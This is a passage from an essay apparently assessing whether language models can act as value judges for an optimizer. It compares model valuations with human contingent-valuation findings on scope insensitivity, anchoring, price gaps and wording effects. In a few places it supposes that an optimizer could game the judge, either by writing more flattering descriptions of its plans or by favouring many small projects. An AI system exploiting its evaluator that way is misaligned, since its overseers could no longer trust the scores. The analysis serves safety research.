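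The study has other limits, most of which Alexander and Kling state. It covers only one good. Many values exceeded the top tax of $3,000, which left some comparisons unscored and let others pass by default. The order of the yes and no options never changed. The models may also have learned what such tests measure from economics texts in their training data. And a model could pass by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, without evaluating the scenario. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing shows that a model's answers are coherent, which is necessary for trusting it as a judge, but not that they are correct.

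### Where models agree with people

Barnett asked only that a judge be about as good as an ordinary human, so agreement with people is a fair test of the proposal. The best evidence for it comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed people pairs of short biographies and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" One biography describes a folk musician from Knoxville who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers had 28 such stories and randomly varied details including income, age at death and whether the text mentioned hardship at work.

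About 3,000 Americans made some 30,000 choices in total, and the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. They collected the model's answers before publishing any of the human results, so the model couldn't have been repeating those results.

Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first (correlations of 0.33 and 0.36). Its choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

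This is less uncanny than it sounds, because people are poor predictors of each other. When the same person saw the same pair about four weeks later, they repeated their choice only 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people follow a fixed preference most of the time and answer at random for some fraction *n* of the time, which makes the correlation between the first and second answers

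(1 − *n*)²

Setting this equal to 0.49 gives an *n* of about 30%. Different people agree with each other less than one person agrees with themselves, so tastes must differ too. The researchers estimate that, without the noise, an average of 20% of people would still prefer the less popular life in a pair. Even a model that always picked the majority's favourite would have a correlation of only about 0.38 with individual choices. GPT-5.4 came close to this limit. The estimates imply that it identified the majority's preference 86% of the time when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points for each.

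GPT-5.4 behaves like a fairly accurate and consistent poll of Americans, but telling it a respondent's age, family situation and attitudes to money and risk barely helped it match that person's judgments. For decisions about lives like these, it seems to meet Barnett's standard if one is content to follow the majority.

GPT-5.4's overall values for the 28 stories closely tracked the human values, but an optimizer also needs exchange rates, such as how much income a longer life is worth, and there the agreement was looser. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued extra years of life 44% more than people did, relative to income, and put 32% less weight on hardship at work, though both gaps were within the margin of error. When it reasoned first, it overvalued extra years by 126% and put 75% too much weight on hardship, and the first gap was too large to be chance. Reasoning made GPT-5.4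 better at predicting choices but worse at matching the trade-offs behind them. GPT-4.1 predicted choices about as well as GPT-5.4 did without reasoning, yet it undervalued longevity by 31%. A model can evidently predict choices well and still have large errors in its exchange rates.

Travel studies show a similar mixture. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o rank driving routes that differed in price, time and whether there were trucks on the road. Its choices implied that an hour of travel time was worth $7.92, within the human range of $6.02 to $10.56 found in the study they were replicating. But when they raised the driver's wage from $15 to $50 an hour, the value rose only from $6.74 to $8.77. The income elasticity stayed below 0.3, which is lower than in people. Alexander and Kling's newest models erred in the other direction.

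In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and told them to decide for a user. The researchers inferred the value of each feature from these choices and compared it with values from an earlier study of human guests. The models' values were mostly too high. Guests would pay HK$437 a night for access to the hotel club, but the inferred value was HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B. The right to cancel was worth HK$122 to guests, compared with between HK$439 and HK$1,616 for the models. But all three models undervalued the harbour view, which was worth HK$771 to guests and between HK$116 and HK$511 according to the models' choices.

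The descriptions are part of the explanation. The prompt mentioned the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails but described the view in a few words. When Reusens and colleagues cut the club's description, the value that all three models placed on the club fell by about half. When they added sunsets and the boats of famous people to the description of the view, the view's value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. A hotel could exploit this by writing longer blurbs, and so could an optimizer that can choose how to describe its plans.

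Kling, in *From Exxon to BP*, asks whether survey values are reliable enough for policy analysis or a lawsuit, which is an easier standard than being exactly right. An estimate that is too low can still justify a project if it exceeds the cost. That reasoning requires knowing the direction of the error. The models' estimates are too high for the club and too low for the view, and their responses to income are too strong in one study and too weak in another, so a single correction won't fix them.

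### Outcomes outside the tested range

All this evidence concerns ordinary cases. The people in Abdel Haq and colleagues' stories die between ages 60 and 90 and earn within a third of the normal pay for their jobs. A powerful optimizer would evaluate much stranger lives.

Suppose two judges value length of life differently. One gives every extra year the same value, while the other's valuation rises with the logarithm of age at death, so each extra year adds a little less than the one before. If both assign the same value to the gain from 60 to 90, then at any age in between they differ by at most about 5% of that gain, which would be hard to detect in a noisy survey. But if the optimizer proposes a life of 900 years, the first judge values the gain over dying at 60 at 28 times the gain from 60 to 90, and the second at less than seven times. We can't tell from data on ordinary lives which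 judge is closer to what people value, and the choice between them could decide whether a society spends most of its resources on extending life.

Verdicts can also become strange on much more familiar options. Yan and colleagues raised the tolls in their route choices without changing the travel times. For a young graduate on a business trip earning $25 an hour, their estimates imply that GPT-4o valued an hour of travel time at about $8 with the original tolls and about $43 with the highest ones. People also value time more highly when the options cost more, so the model may have picked up this pattern from them. Whatever the cause, an optimizer that proposes new options can change the exchange rate between time and money that it is supposed to use.

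Reusens and colleagues got more extreme results by changing what they told Gemini about the user. When the user was on a business trip with all expenses paid by the company, which is an ordinary situation, the implied value of club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562 a night, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because price should hardly matter when someone else pays, and dividing by a price weight close to zero gives a very large number. But when they also showed Gemini three earlier occasions on which the user had chosen the more expensive room, Gemini preferred higher prices in themselves, according to the fitted model.

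None of this proves that a judge would fail on outcomes far from everyday life. A model trained on a lot of fiction and philosophy might extend human values to new cases much as a thoughtful person would. But we can't confirm this by comparing its judgments with people's, because people have no settled answers about 900-year lives. We can't test criterion validity either, since nobody has lived with such outcomes.

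The remaining checks are construct tests. A researcher can describe a strange outcome in several ways to see whether the verdicts agree, or improve it in some obvious respect to see whether the score rises. The second test requires agreement about what counts as better, which is harder to find as outcomes get stranger. Few people would dispute that rescuing more birds is at least as good as rescuing fewer, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether a world with twice as many happy people is better.

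## Whether judged value rises with the amount at stake

When options differ only in quantity, such as the number of birds rescued, an optimizer only needs a judge that scores the larger quantity higher. But most choices involve trade-offs between birds and money, people or risk, so the size of the increase in score also matters. In surveys, people sometimes fail to value the larger quantity more highly, and their valuations usually rise by far less than the quantity does.

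### The bird survey and the adding-up test

The best-known example comes from a 1992 study that Exxon paid for. William Desvousges and a team at the Research Triangle Institute asked people what they would pay for nets to cover oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. One group read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Taken literally, these answers imply that two projects that save 2,000 birds each are worth $160 together, more than one that saves 200,000.

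*Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) collects similar results. People in Toronto offered hardly more to clean every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean the lakes of a single region. Residents of four western American states would pay 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect just one. British respondents would pay 29% more to prevent three times as many road injuries.

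Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch started much of this debate with a 1992 paper on what they called embedding. People valued a good less when they considered it as part of a bundle than when they considered it alone, according to the summary in Lopes and Kipperberg's *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2020). In a 1993 study by Kemp and Maxwell, people who considered only protection from oil spills off Alaska valued it at $85. Others first said what they would pay for environmental protection in general, then divided that sum among narrower and narrower causes, and they valued the same protection at 29 cents.

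Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and other critics proposed a stricter check, the adding-up test. Suppose a household would pay $30 to clean up a river and, once it had the clean river, $20 more to clean up a lake. It should then pay $50 for both, apart from a small correction for the money it has already spent:

WTP(river and lake) = WTP(river) + WTP(lake, given the river)

The lake may be worth less to people who already have somewhere to swim. The last term allows for this, so a respondent can't fail the test just because the second good adds less value than the first.

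*An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) applied this test to a package of water improvements, using procedures meant to encourage truthful answers. The values of the parts did not add up to the value of the whole package. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either the survey had not drawn out truthful answers or people's true preferences do not follow standard economic theory. The second possibility is no better for Barnett's proposal than the first, because if the values of an outcome's parts don't add up, its total value depends on how someone divides it.

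In *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, the economist John Whitehead disputed the result, pointing out that support for the policies did not fall steadily as the cost rose and that many people still voted yes at the highest costs. Averages calculated from such data depend on the statistical method, and with two of three alternative methods Whitehead found no significant gap between the whole and the sum of its parts. In *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024), he admitted an error in his original comparison. He had checked whether two confidence intervals overlapped, but they can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. He recalculated the intervals by another method and found that the one for the whole package was wide enough to contain the sum of the parts. But a test with intervals that wide could also miss a large gap between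 the whole and the sum of its parts, so these data provide little support for the stated-preference method. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. By Whitehead's account, BP funded the critics after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, while he worked on Florida's damage claim.

### How much the value should rise

Richard Carson, who led the *Exxon Valdez* survey, argued that careful surveys find that people value a larger quantity more. His 1997 review listed many studies that had rejected the hypothesis that people are insensitive to quantity, and highlighted two large face-to-face surveys from 1994 that used extensive visual aids. In each, people offered to pay more for the larger good, and a difference that big would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if quantity had no effect. Carson thought respondents had to understand the good, find the plan for providing it plausible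 and think about their answers for a survey to detect this effect.

The bird survey did poorly by this standard. The researchers recruited people in shopping malls and told them what share of the bird population each number of deaths represented: much less than 1%, less than 1% or about 2%. These percentages were all small, which mattered to any respondent who paid attention to them. Other surveys let people value something different from what the researcher intended. Lopes and Kipperberg list 13 explanations that economists have offered for weak responses, and several concern the survey itself. For example, people may doubt that a large programme will work as well as a small one, or treat a small area as a symbol of a much larger one. A small sample can also hide a real difference.

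Kahneman and colleagues were not persuaded by one of Carson's two surveys, which concerned the effects of the pesticide DDT in Los Angeles Harbor. One group valued the recovery of two fish, the white croaker and the kelp bass. Another group valued the recovery of the same fish plus the peregrine falcon and the bald eagle, and offered to pay more. People would do this if they counted all four species, but also if they considered only the most appealing one, so the survey didn't show that they added up the values of the species.

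A weak response to the amount at stake can also be legitimate, because each additional unit of a good may be worth less than the last. In a study of giant panda conservation, people would pay $0.72 per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat and virtually nothing for a further hectare once there were 200. This is reasonable if most of the value comes from having some pandas at all. Kahneman and colleagues thought such explanations could not account for results as flat as the bird survey's, because the sums were too small for people to be running out of money and reminding respondents of similar goods they already had barely changed their answers. They added that polluters would benefit if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes really satisfied most of the demand for clean lakes.

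Whitehead proposed in 2016 that researchers report the elasticity of value with respect to quantity, not only whether a survey passes the scope test. An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to quantity, and 0 means that it doesn't rise at all. Economists haven't agreed on how high the elasticity should be. Standard theory permits anything between 0 and 1, and some economists have suggested minimums of 0.2 or 0.5. Whitehead counts any elasticity clearly above 0 as plausible, which tests little more than whether value rises with quantity.

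The usual formula also makes weak responses look stronger than they are when the quantities are far apart. It divides the change in value by the average of the two values, does the same for quantity, and takes the ratio:

elasticity = ((*V*₂ − *V*₁) / average *V*) / ((*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) / average *Q*)

The denominator can never exceed 2, however much the quantity increases. The logarithmic formula, ln(*V*₂/*V*₁) / ln(*Q*₂/*Q*₁), avoids this limit and gives the constant elasticity that would connect the two points. The table applies both formulas to results that Kahneman and colleagues cite.

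| Good | Quantity multiplied by | Value multiplied by | Usual formula | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved from oil ponds | 100 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Risk of death from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4.03 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the water study, which comes from a review by Carson and Robert Mitchell, people offered only four times as much to remove a risk 600 times as large. By the usual formula, that result is still above even the stricter minimum of 0.5.

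In Lopes and Kipperberg's study, the answer also depended heavily on the analysis. They asked 1,400 Norwegians online what they would pay to prevent an oil spill in the Lofoten islands, and each person considered one of four spill sizes. Average willingness to pay rose with size, from 1,086 to 1,418, 1,639 and 1,869 kroner a year, but only the difference between the smallest and largest spills was statistically significant. The elasticity between those two was 0.27. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers accounted for how likely respondents thought each spill was, and fell to 0.08 when they dropped the assumption that people's values follow a bell curve. They had also excluded a quarter of the respondents, mainly for giving reasons such as distrust of the survey or a wish to support all good environmental causes. When those people were included, willingness to pay rose less with spill size.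 Excluding them is defensible if the aim is to measure what preventing a spill is worth, but a language model's training data includes text written by people who support every good cause.

Reviews of the whole literature find mixed results. *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, a 2017 review by Burrows and several co-authors, examined whether the values people place on goods they don't use rise with quantity, and whether they rise enough. When different people valued the different amounts, 27 of the 59 studies failed the first test. In 2012 Desvousges, Mathews and Train found that only a little over a third of scope studies passed outright. Whitehead objects that this count marks papers down for reporting unfavourable analyses. One of Whitehead's own papers counted as a pass because a referee had made the authors cut the analyses in which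 the effect disappeared, while another counted as mixed because it reported such analyses. The complaint about the "mixed" category is fair, but the first example suggests that some of the passes are weaker than they look.

More recent work shows that people can respond strongly to the amount at stake under good conditions. In *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, a London School of Economics working paper, Chung (2025) showed 246 participants nine minutes of the Amazon rainforest, either on a tablet or through a virtual reality headset in a hot, humid room scented like wet soil. Each participant then valued protecting 20% of the forest and protecting 50%. The average offer rose from £6.27 to £10.49 in the tablet group and from £7.20 to £12.76 in the headset group. The elasticities were 0.576 and 0.588, so the headset made almost no difference to scope sensitivity. Participants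 who had to make real rather than hypothetical donations offered much less on average, but their average offers still rose by 57% with the tablet and 73% with the headset.

Chung's results are among the better human ones, but the design made it easier to answer consistently. Each participant saw both percentages, on a satellite map that zoomed to show the size of each area, and could easily notice that one was larger. The bird survey, by contrast, asked each person about one number. Chung's study also had no group that only read a description, so it can't show that the pictures caused the response.

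### Why people neglect quantity

The most influential explanation is judgment by prototype. When people read about birds drowning in oil, they imagine something like one exhausted bird with black, soaked feathers, and they respond to how bad that image is. The image is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000, so the number has little effect on their response. Kahneman and colleagues point to the same habit in judgments unrelated to public goods. People who rate a painful experience as a whole tend to judge it by a typical moment and neglect how long it lasted. They can even rate it as less unpleasant when it continues for longer with milder pain, although the extra pain makes the experience worse overall.

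When the amount is easy to notice and interpret, people do use it, but they seem to add it to their feeling about the prototype when they should multiply. In one experiment, Kahneman and Ilana Ritov told people that a species in a coastal reserve had declined by a given percentage, and varied both the species and the percentage. People rated how important the problem was or divided $40 between that species and a general environmental fund. A larger decline raised the answers by nearly the same amount for every species, popular or not. But if dolphins matter more than an obscure species, increasing the decline from a quarter to a half should raise the answer more for dolphins. People who add correctly judge a larger decline in any one species to be worse, but they misjudge the trade-offs between species.

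This explanation works best for many copies of one thing. A list of different goods has no single typical member, and there is some evidence that people judge such a list by its most valuable item, as they may have done with the eagles.

Kahneman and Knetsch explained embedding differently. They proposed that people who offer money for a public good are buying moral satisfaction, which economists also call a warm glow. Giving $80 to save some birds feels about as good as giving it to save more. In Norway, Lopes and Kipperberg found a stronger response to the size of the spill when they allowed for people whose reasons suggested a warm glow, with the elasticity rising from 0.27 to 0.38. This supports the explanation but leaves most of the flatness unexplained. A warm glow has no obvious equivalent in a language model, which donates nothing, although a model might learn the resulting pattern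 of answers from human text.

Kahneman and colleagues generalized these ideas into a theory that dollar answers express attitudes. In psychology, an attitude is roughly how much someone likes or dislikes a thing, and people can express the same attitude by smiling, voting, giving money or circling a number. Kahneman and Ritov tested this in 1994 with 1,441 visitors to a science museum in San Francisco. They described 37 public problems, each with a proposed remedy. Each visitor used only one scale, which measured willingness to pay, political support, the importance of the problem, or the satisfaction of contributing. The average answers ranked the problems in much the same order on every scale, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.87, almost as high as one would expect from repeating a single measure.

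Kahneman and colleagues wrote an answer as a sum:

answer = *A* + *S* + *e*

*A* is the attitude that all the scales share, *S* is whatever is specific to one scale, and *e* is error. In their data, *A* explained much more of the variation than *S* did. They concluded that weak responses to quantity are inevitable and that better questionnaires won't remove them.

The correlations alone can't establish that answers express attitudes rather than economic preferences, because someone with perfectly consistent economic preferences would probably also rank important problems high on all four scales. The evidence from quantities is better, because stated values should clearly rise with quantity if they reflect economic preferences, but needn't if they express attitudes. Calling insensitivity to quantity "inevitable" goes too far if it means that people can't respond to quantity at all, since Chung's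 participants did. Kahneman and colleagues meant the narrower claim that answers will not reliably add up, which neither Carson's surveys nor Chung's contradict.

### Asking how good an outcome is

The attitude theory is a criticism of dollar answers, but it applies more strongly to a question that asks directly whether an outcome is good. Defenders of contingent valuation can at least argue that a dollar figure is meant to measure an amount. It has a natural zero and no upper limit, so a respondent who cares about 200,000 birds can always name a larger sum. A good-or-bad question comes close to asking for the attitude itself. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate many different things on scales such as good–bad, kind–cruel and large–small. One main component accounted for about half of the variation in the ratings, and good–bad was among the scales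 that measured it best.

If the theory is right, a person who calls both bird rescues "very good" is correctly reporting a favourable attitude to rescuing birds. The error comes when someone treats that report as a measure of how much good each rescue does.

The meaning of "good" also depends on the kind of thing being judged. Kahneman and colleagues point out that people call a subcompact car small and a bald eagle big, although the car is far larger, because they compare cars with cars and birds with birds. Similarly, a successful bird rescue might be very good as rescues go, and a cure for malaria very good as medical advances go. If a judge model uses the word as people do, it could give the two similar scores when it judges them separately.

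In Kahneman and Ritov's data, differences between the problems accounted for two to four times as much of the variation in ratings as in dollar answers, because people differ so much in the sums they name. Ratings may therefore measure people's attitudes more reliably than dollar answers do, but still give little information about the amount at stake.

Whether judged value rises with the amount at stake also depends on the question asked. In an experiment on lawsuits, people's ratings of how outrageous a company's behaviour was did not depend on whether the victim's injuries were mild or severe. The severity of the harm did affect the answers when others rated how severely to punish the company or set damages in dollars. We should not expect a judgment to change with a quantity that the question makes irrelevant. A developer could instead ask how many birds an outcome saves and multiply that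 number by a value per bird in a separate step. But then someone has to decide which quantities count and how much each is worth, which developers use a judge model to avoid.

### Single ratings and comparisons in language models

An informal test in 2023 found much the same weakness in GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The tester asked what share of its revenue a company should spend on a problem that cost each affected employee one working day a week, and varied the share of staff affected. Once the problem affected more than a quarter of the workforce, the model always gave the same answer. Letting it reason in writing didn't fix this. But when the tester put all the questions in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, its answers rose with the share of staff affected.

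A much more careful study found the same contrast in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The models answered on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings changed little with the amount. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings averaged about 38 for wins of up to £2 and about 50 for wins of £6 or more.

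Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with a power law, in which the rating grows as the amount raised to some exponent *ρ*:

rating = *β* × amount^*ρ*

If the exponent *ρ* is 1, the rating is proportional to the amount. For single ratings, the estimates of *ρ* were between 0.01 and 0.37. Even at 0.37, winning 60 times as much money multiplies the rating by only about 4.5, and at 0.01 the rating rises by 4%. A well-known estimate of *ρ* from human choices is 0.88.

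They then gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, all the amounts in one prompt. The exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, meaning the ratings were nearly proportional to the amounts. When the models rated one amount at a time but could see their previous ratings, the results fell in between. Ratings of rising and falling share prices showed the same pattern. Most of the nine models also handled the amounts well when they chose between a gamble and a sure sum. Five of them took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure sum. The models could evidently use the amounts, even though their ratings hardly reflected them when they rated each amount on its own.

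Like the models, people respond more to quantity when they see several amounts together. The flat pattern also appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as a chat assistant (with an exponent of about 0.07), so it probably comes at least partly from human-written text. But most of the models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, while people in the same kind of experiment rate them about equally, so the pattern isn't a simple copy of human feeling.

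The study's question differs importantly from Barnett's. Happiness about winning money may well level off, so a flat rating of that feeling isn't necessarily wrong. A flat rating is harder to defend for saving lives, since the two-hundredth person has as much to lose as the first. But the finding is a reason for caution about scoring each outcome in its own prompt, the least expensive way to use a judge model.

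Scoring outcomes together would help, but the near-proportional ratings may partly reflect how a model fills in a list. If the amounts go up to £12 and the scale ends at 50, an obvious approach is to give £12 the top mark and space the others evenly below it. With £1,200 added to the list, the rating for £12 would presumably fall close to zero. Ratings would be proportional within each list but not comparable between lists, and an optimizer that considers millions of outcomes can't fit them all in one prompt.

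### The logarithm of quantity

Comparing outcomes in pairs avoids the fixed scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues used pairwise choices to value outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", such as a number of lives saved in a particular country. For each good they fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

They report that a logarithmic curve often fits very well. Every tenfold increase then adds the same amount of value, so going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much as going from 10 million to 100 million. If the curve's coefficient *a* is positive, value always rises with the amount, but far less than proportionally.

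When outcomes are uncertain, a planner that maximises the fitted score can choose an option that saves far fewer people on average. Suppose it can save 100 people for certain or toss a coin between saving 1 and saving 5,000. The coin toss saves about 2,500 people on average, but the planner takes the certain 100 because ln(100) is 4.6, while the average of ln(1) and ln(5,000) is 4.3. The values of *a* and *b* don't affect this choice.

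The curves also make the exchange rate between two goods depend on the amounts. Setting the value of *N* units of *X* equal to that of *M* units of *Y* gives

*M* = *N*^(*a*_X / *a*_Y) × exp((*b*_X − *b*_Y) / *a*_Y)

If the two slopes are equal, the exponent is 1 and the exchange rate is constant. If the slope for *X* is twice the slope for *Y* and the *b* terms are equal, 10 units of *X* are worth 100 of *Y*, but 100 are worth 10,000. Curves like these produced Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Without the slopes, a reader can't tell whether the same rate would hold for a thousand lives.

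It would be a mistake to conclude that the models place a low value on additional lives. Pairwise fits measure value in units of noise, and if one puts the logarithmic curve into the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of choosing *N*₁ units over *N*₂ becomes

P = *N*₁^*a* / (*N*₁^*a* + *N*₂^*a*)

The fitted probability of choosing the larger quantity depends only on the ratio of the two quantities. A good fit therefore means that a model chooses as consistently between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000. A judge that valued every life equally, but was as likely to confuse 10 with 20 as 1,000 with 2,000, would produce the same curve. Whatever the cause, an optimizer that uses the fitted values as its score acts as if each additional life mattered less than the one before.

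In Zhou and Ackerman's fits for Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, saving 2 humans had a value of 2.27 and saving 60 humans had a value of 2.91. The 58 additional people raised the value by 0.64, while going from saving one cockroach to saving two humans raised it by 4.43. The model ranked the outcomes sensibly, but a rescue plan based on the differences between these values would give far too little weight to saving more people.

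More capable models more often assign higher values to larger amounts. But a model can pass a scope test even if its values barely rise with the amount, as Alexander and Kling's water-quality results showed. An optimizer could raise its score from such a model more easily by doing many small projects than by completing a large one.

### Numbers shown in pictures

Barnett imagined a judge that could look at images as well as read. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models take account of numbers equally well in text and in images. They used nine moral dilemmas in which an action saves some people but sacrifices others, and varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1 while keeping everything else about the people the same. They gave six models each dilemma either as text or as a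 picture in the style of a sandbox video game, which showed the scene and included the written description.

When the dilemmas were presented as text, most of the models acted more often as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose. Llama 3.2 90B acted about 10% of the time when ten people would die to save one, and 60% of the time when one would die to save ten. With pictures, Llama acted between 30% and 35% of the time whatever the ratio. LLaVA 1.6 34B rarely acted with text but almost always did with pictures, even when the action killed ten people to save one.

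All six models could transcribe the writing in the picture with more than 95% accuracy, so they had not simply failed to read it. Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something in the models like people's fast, intuitive thinking. That analogy is loose, and the experiment doesn't test it against more ordinary explanations, such as the models having had less training in reasoning from images. The gap between text and pictures may have narrowed since, because the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent between them than the smaller one, and all six models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

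Yang and colleagues also tried a third version, in which each model first described the picture in writing and copied out the text in it, then decided using only what it had written. Most of the models' responses to the ratio returned to roughly what they had been with text. The information about the numbers was the same in all three versions, so a developer who wants a judge to weigh the number of lives in a scene should probably have it describe the scene first.

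## How wording and question format change the verdict

A value function should give an outcome the same score regardless of the question's wording or format. But people's survey answers depend on whether a question asks for a price or a choice, and even on which price they hear first. Language models show some of these inconsistencies but not others, and a few that people don't show.

### Buying and selling prices

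An economist can ask what a household would pay to gain a clean lake (its willingness to pay, or WTP) or what it would demand to give one up (its willingness to accept, or WTA). Under standard theory, the two should usually be close when the sums are small compared with income, but people demand far more than they would pay. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that WTA averaged about seven times WTP. The ratio was about three for ordinary goods and about ten for public goods and others without a market. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found a typical ratio of a little over three.

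The usual explanation is loss aversion, meaning that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. The value they place on a forest then depends on whether they think of it as already theirs. If a judge model had the same bias, a planner could change the model's ranking of two plans by changing which one is described as the status quo.

*Sparks of Rationality* reports the opposite gap in models. Researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to state buying and selling prices for the same objects under otherwise identical descriptions. Its selling prices were lower than its buying prices on average, and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to quote a fair price where a person would bargain, but they didn't test this. The reversed gap is still inconsistent, because a trader could repeatedly buy an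 object from such a model at its low selling price and sell it back at its higher buying price. The experiment also doesn't show how models would value public goods, where the human gap is widest.

### Anchoring on a price

A 1998 paper by Donald Green and three colleagues, including Kahneman and McFadden, reports what visitors to a San Francisco museum said they would pay each year to protect 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. Visitors who heard no price offered $64 on average. The average was $20 among those first asked whether they would pay $5, and $143 among those first asked about $400. Each extra dollar in an arbitrary opening price therefore added about 31 cents to the average offer. This effect, called anchoring, is a particular problem for referendum surveys because every household hears a price before it answers.

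Anchoring also affects language models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that found the effect in numerical estimates, negotiations and other decisions. It also cites evidence that models with little confidence in an answer remain susceptible even when the answer is correct. A judge model would presumably have little confidence about outcomes unlike any in its training data. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), researchers simulated price negotiations and measured how much a seller's anchor worsened the buyer's result. They found no significant correlation between the buyer's personality and its susceptibility. Bargaining over a price is different from valuing seabirds, so we can't infer from these results how far an arbitrary price would move a model's valuation of a public good.

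### Choosing, pricing and rating

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the $16, because both are amounts of money.

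Careless answers can also produce reversals. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) explains that researchers therefore compare the number of people who choose the safer bet but value the riskier one more highly with the number who do the opposite. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, the second group was much smaller.

The setting of a decision sometimes affects people's choices more than the prices they say they would pay. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, a paper in *Management Science*, reports 22 studies comparing these effects. In one, people chose between two macarons sooner and three macarons a week later. The share who chose three rose from 43% when the sooner delivery was immediate to 88% when both deliveries were about a year away. Other participants stated what they would pay for each option,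 and the share who valued three macarons more highly rose only from 76% to 88%. In a study of home-cleaning services, the share who chose the larger but later package rose from 35% to 81% when both dates moved further away, but nearly everyone offered more money for it in either case.

The researchers think this happens because naming a price makes people recall what similar things cost elsewhere, so the immediate setting matters less. They expect this effect only for goods with features that track market prices, such as the number of macarons. Asking a judge model for dollar values therefore probably won't make its judgments more stable, because few of the outcomes it would score have a market price.

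In the closest test of pricing against choosing in models, Ford and colleagues found that stated prices and price comparisons clearly favoured different items in up to an eighth of cases. Marks and Vollberg found a larger mismatch between rating and choosing. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 or more the top rating of about +50, but rated losses of the same size at only about −26. If it chose by these ratings, it would accept a coin toss to win or lose £10, since the average rating is +12. But when the models chose between gambles and sure sums, the extra weight on gains largely disappeared. The estimated weight they gave losses relative to gains ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means equal weight, compared with about 2 for people. A developer would therefore get different value functions from the same model by collecting ratings than by collecting choices.

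### Yes-or-no questions

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that this tendency shifts answers by about 10%. It may help explain why referendum questions, which ask for a yes or no to a stated price, produce higher values than open-ended questions, which ask people to name an amount. In 1996, Thomas Brown and colleagues reviewed experiments that had used both formats and found that the yes-or-no format gave average values about 1.1 to nearly 5 times as high. Anchoring on the stated price could also raise the values. Some economists argue instead that open-ended answers are too low, because people who can't work out the most they would pay name what seems a fair contribution.

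Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern in Alexander and Kling's water-quality study, where it voted for taxes well above the maximum it stated separately. Braun tested for yes-saying itself by asking five models about 3,400 English questions about legal texts in several wordings. The neutral wording offered two labels, such as "valid" or "void". When Braun instead asked a yes-or-no question about the first label, the number of answers rejecting that label rose by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that models, unlike people, lean towards the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

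Braun's own counts suggest otherwise. The experiment also asked models whether they agreed and whether they disagreed with the same statements. A model with no leaning towards either word would say "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so half of its answers would be "yes". "Yes" made up 60% to 65% of answers from the four open models, which looks like ordinary yes-saying, but only 49% of answers from GPT-4o. The neutral questions always listed the same label first, so a habit of picking the first option could explain why that label lost support in the yes-or-no version.

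### Advice that reverses with the question

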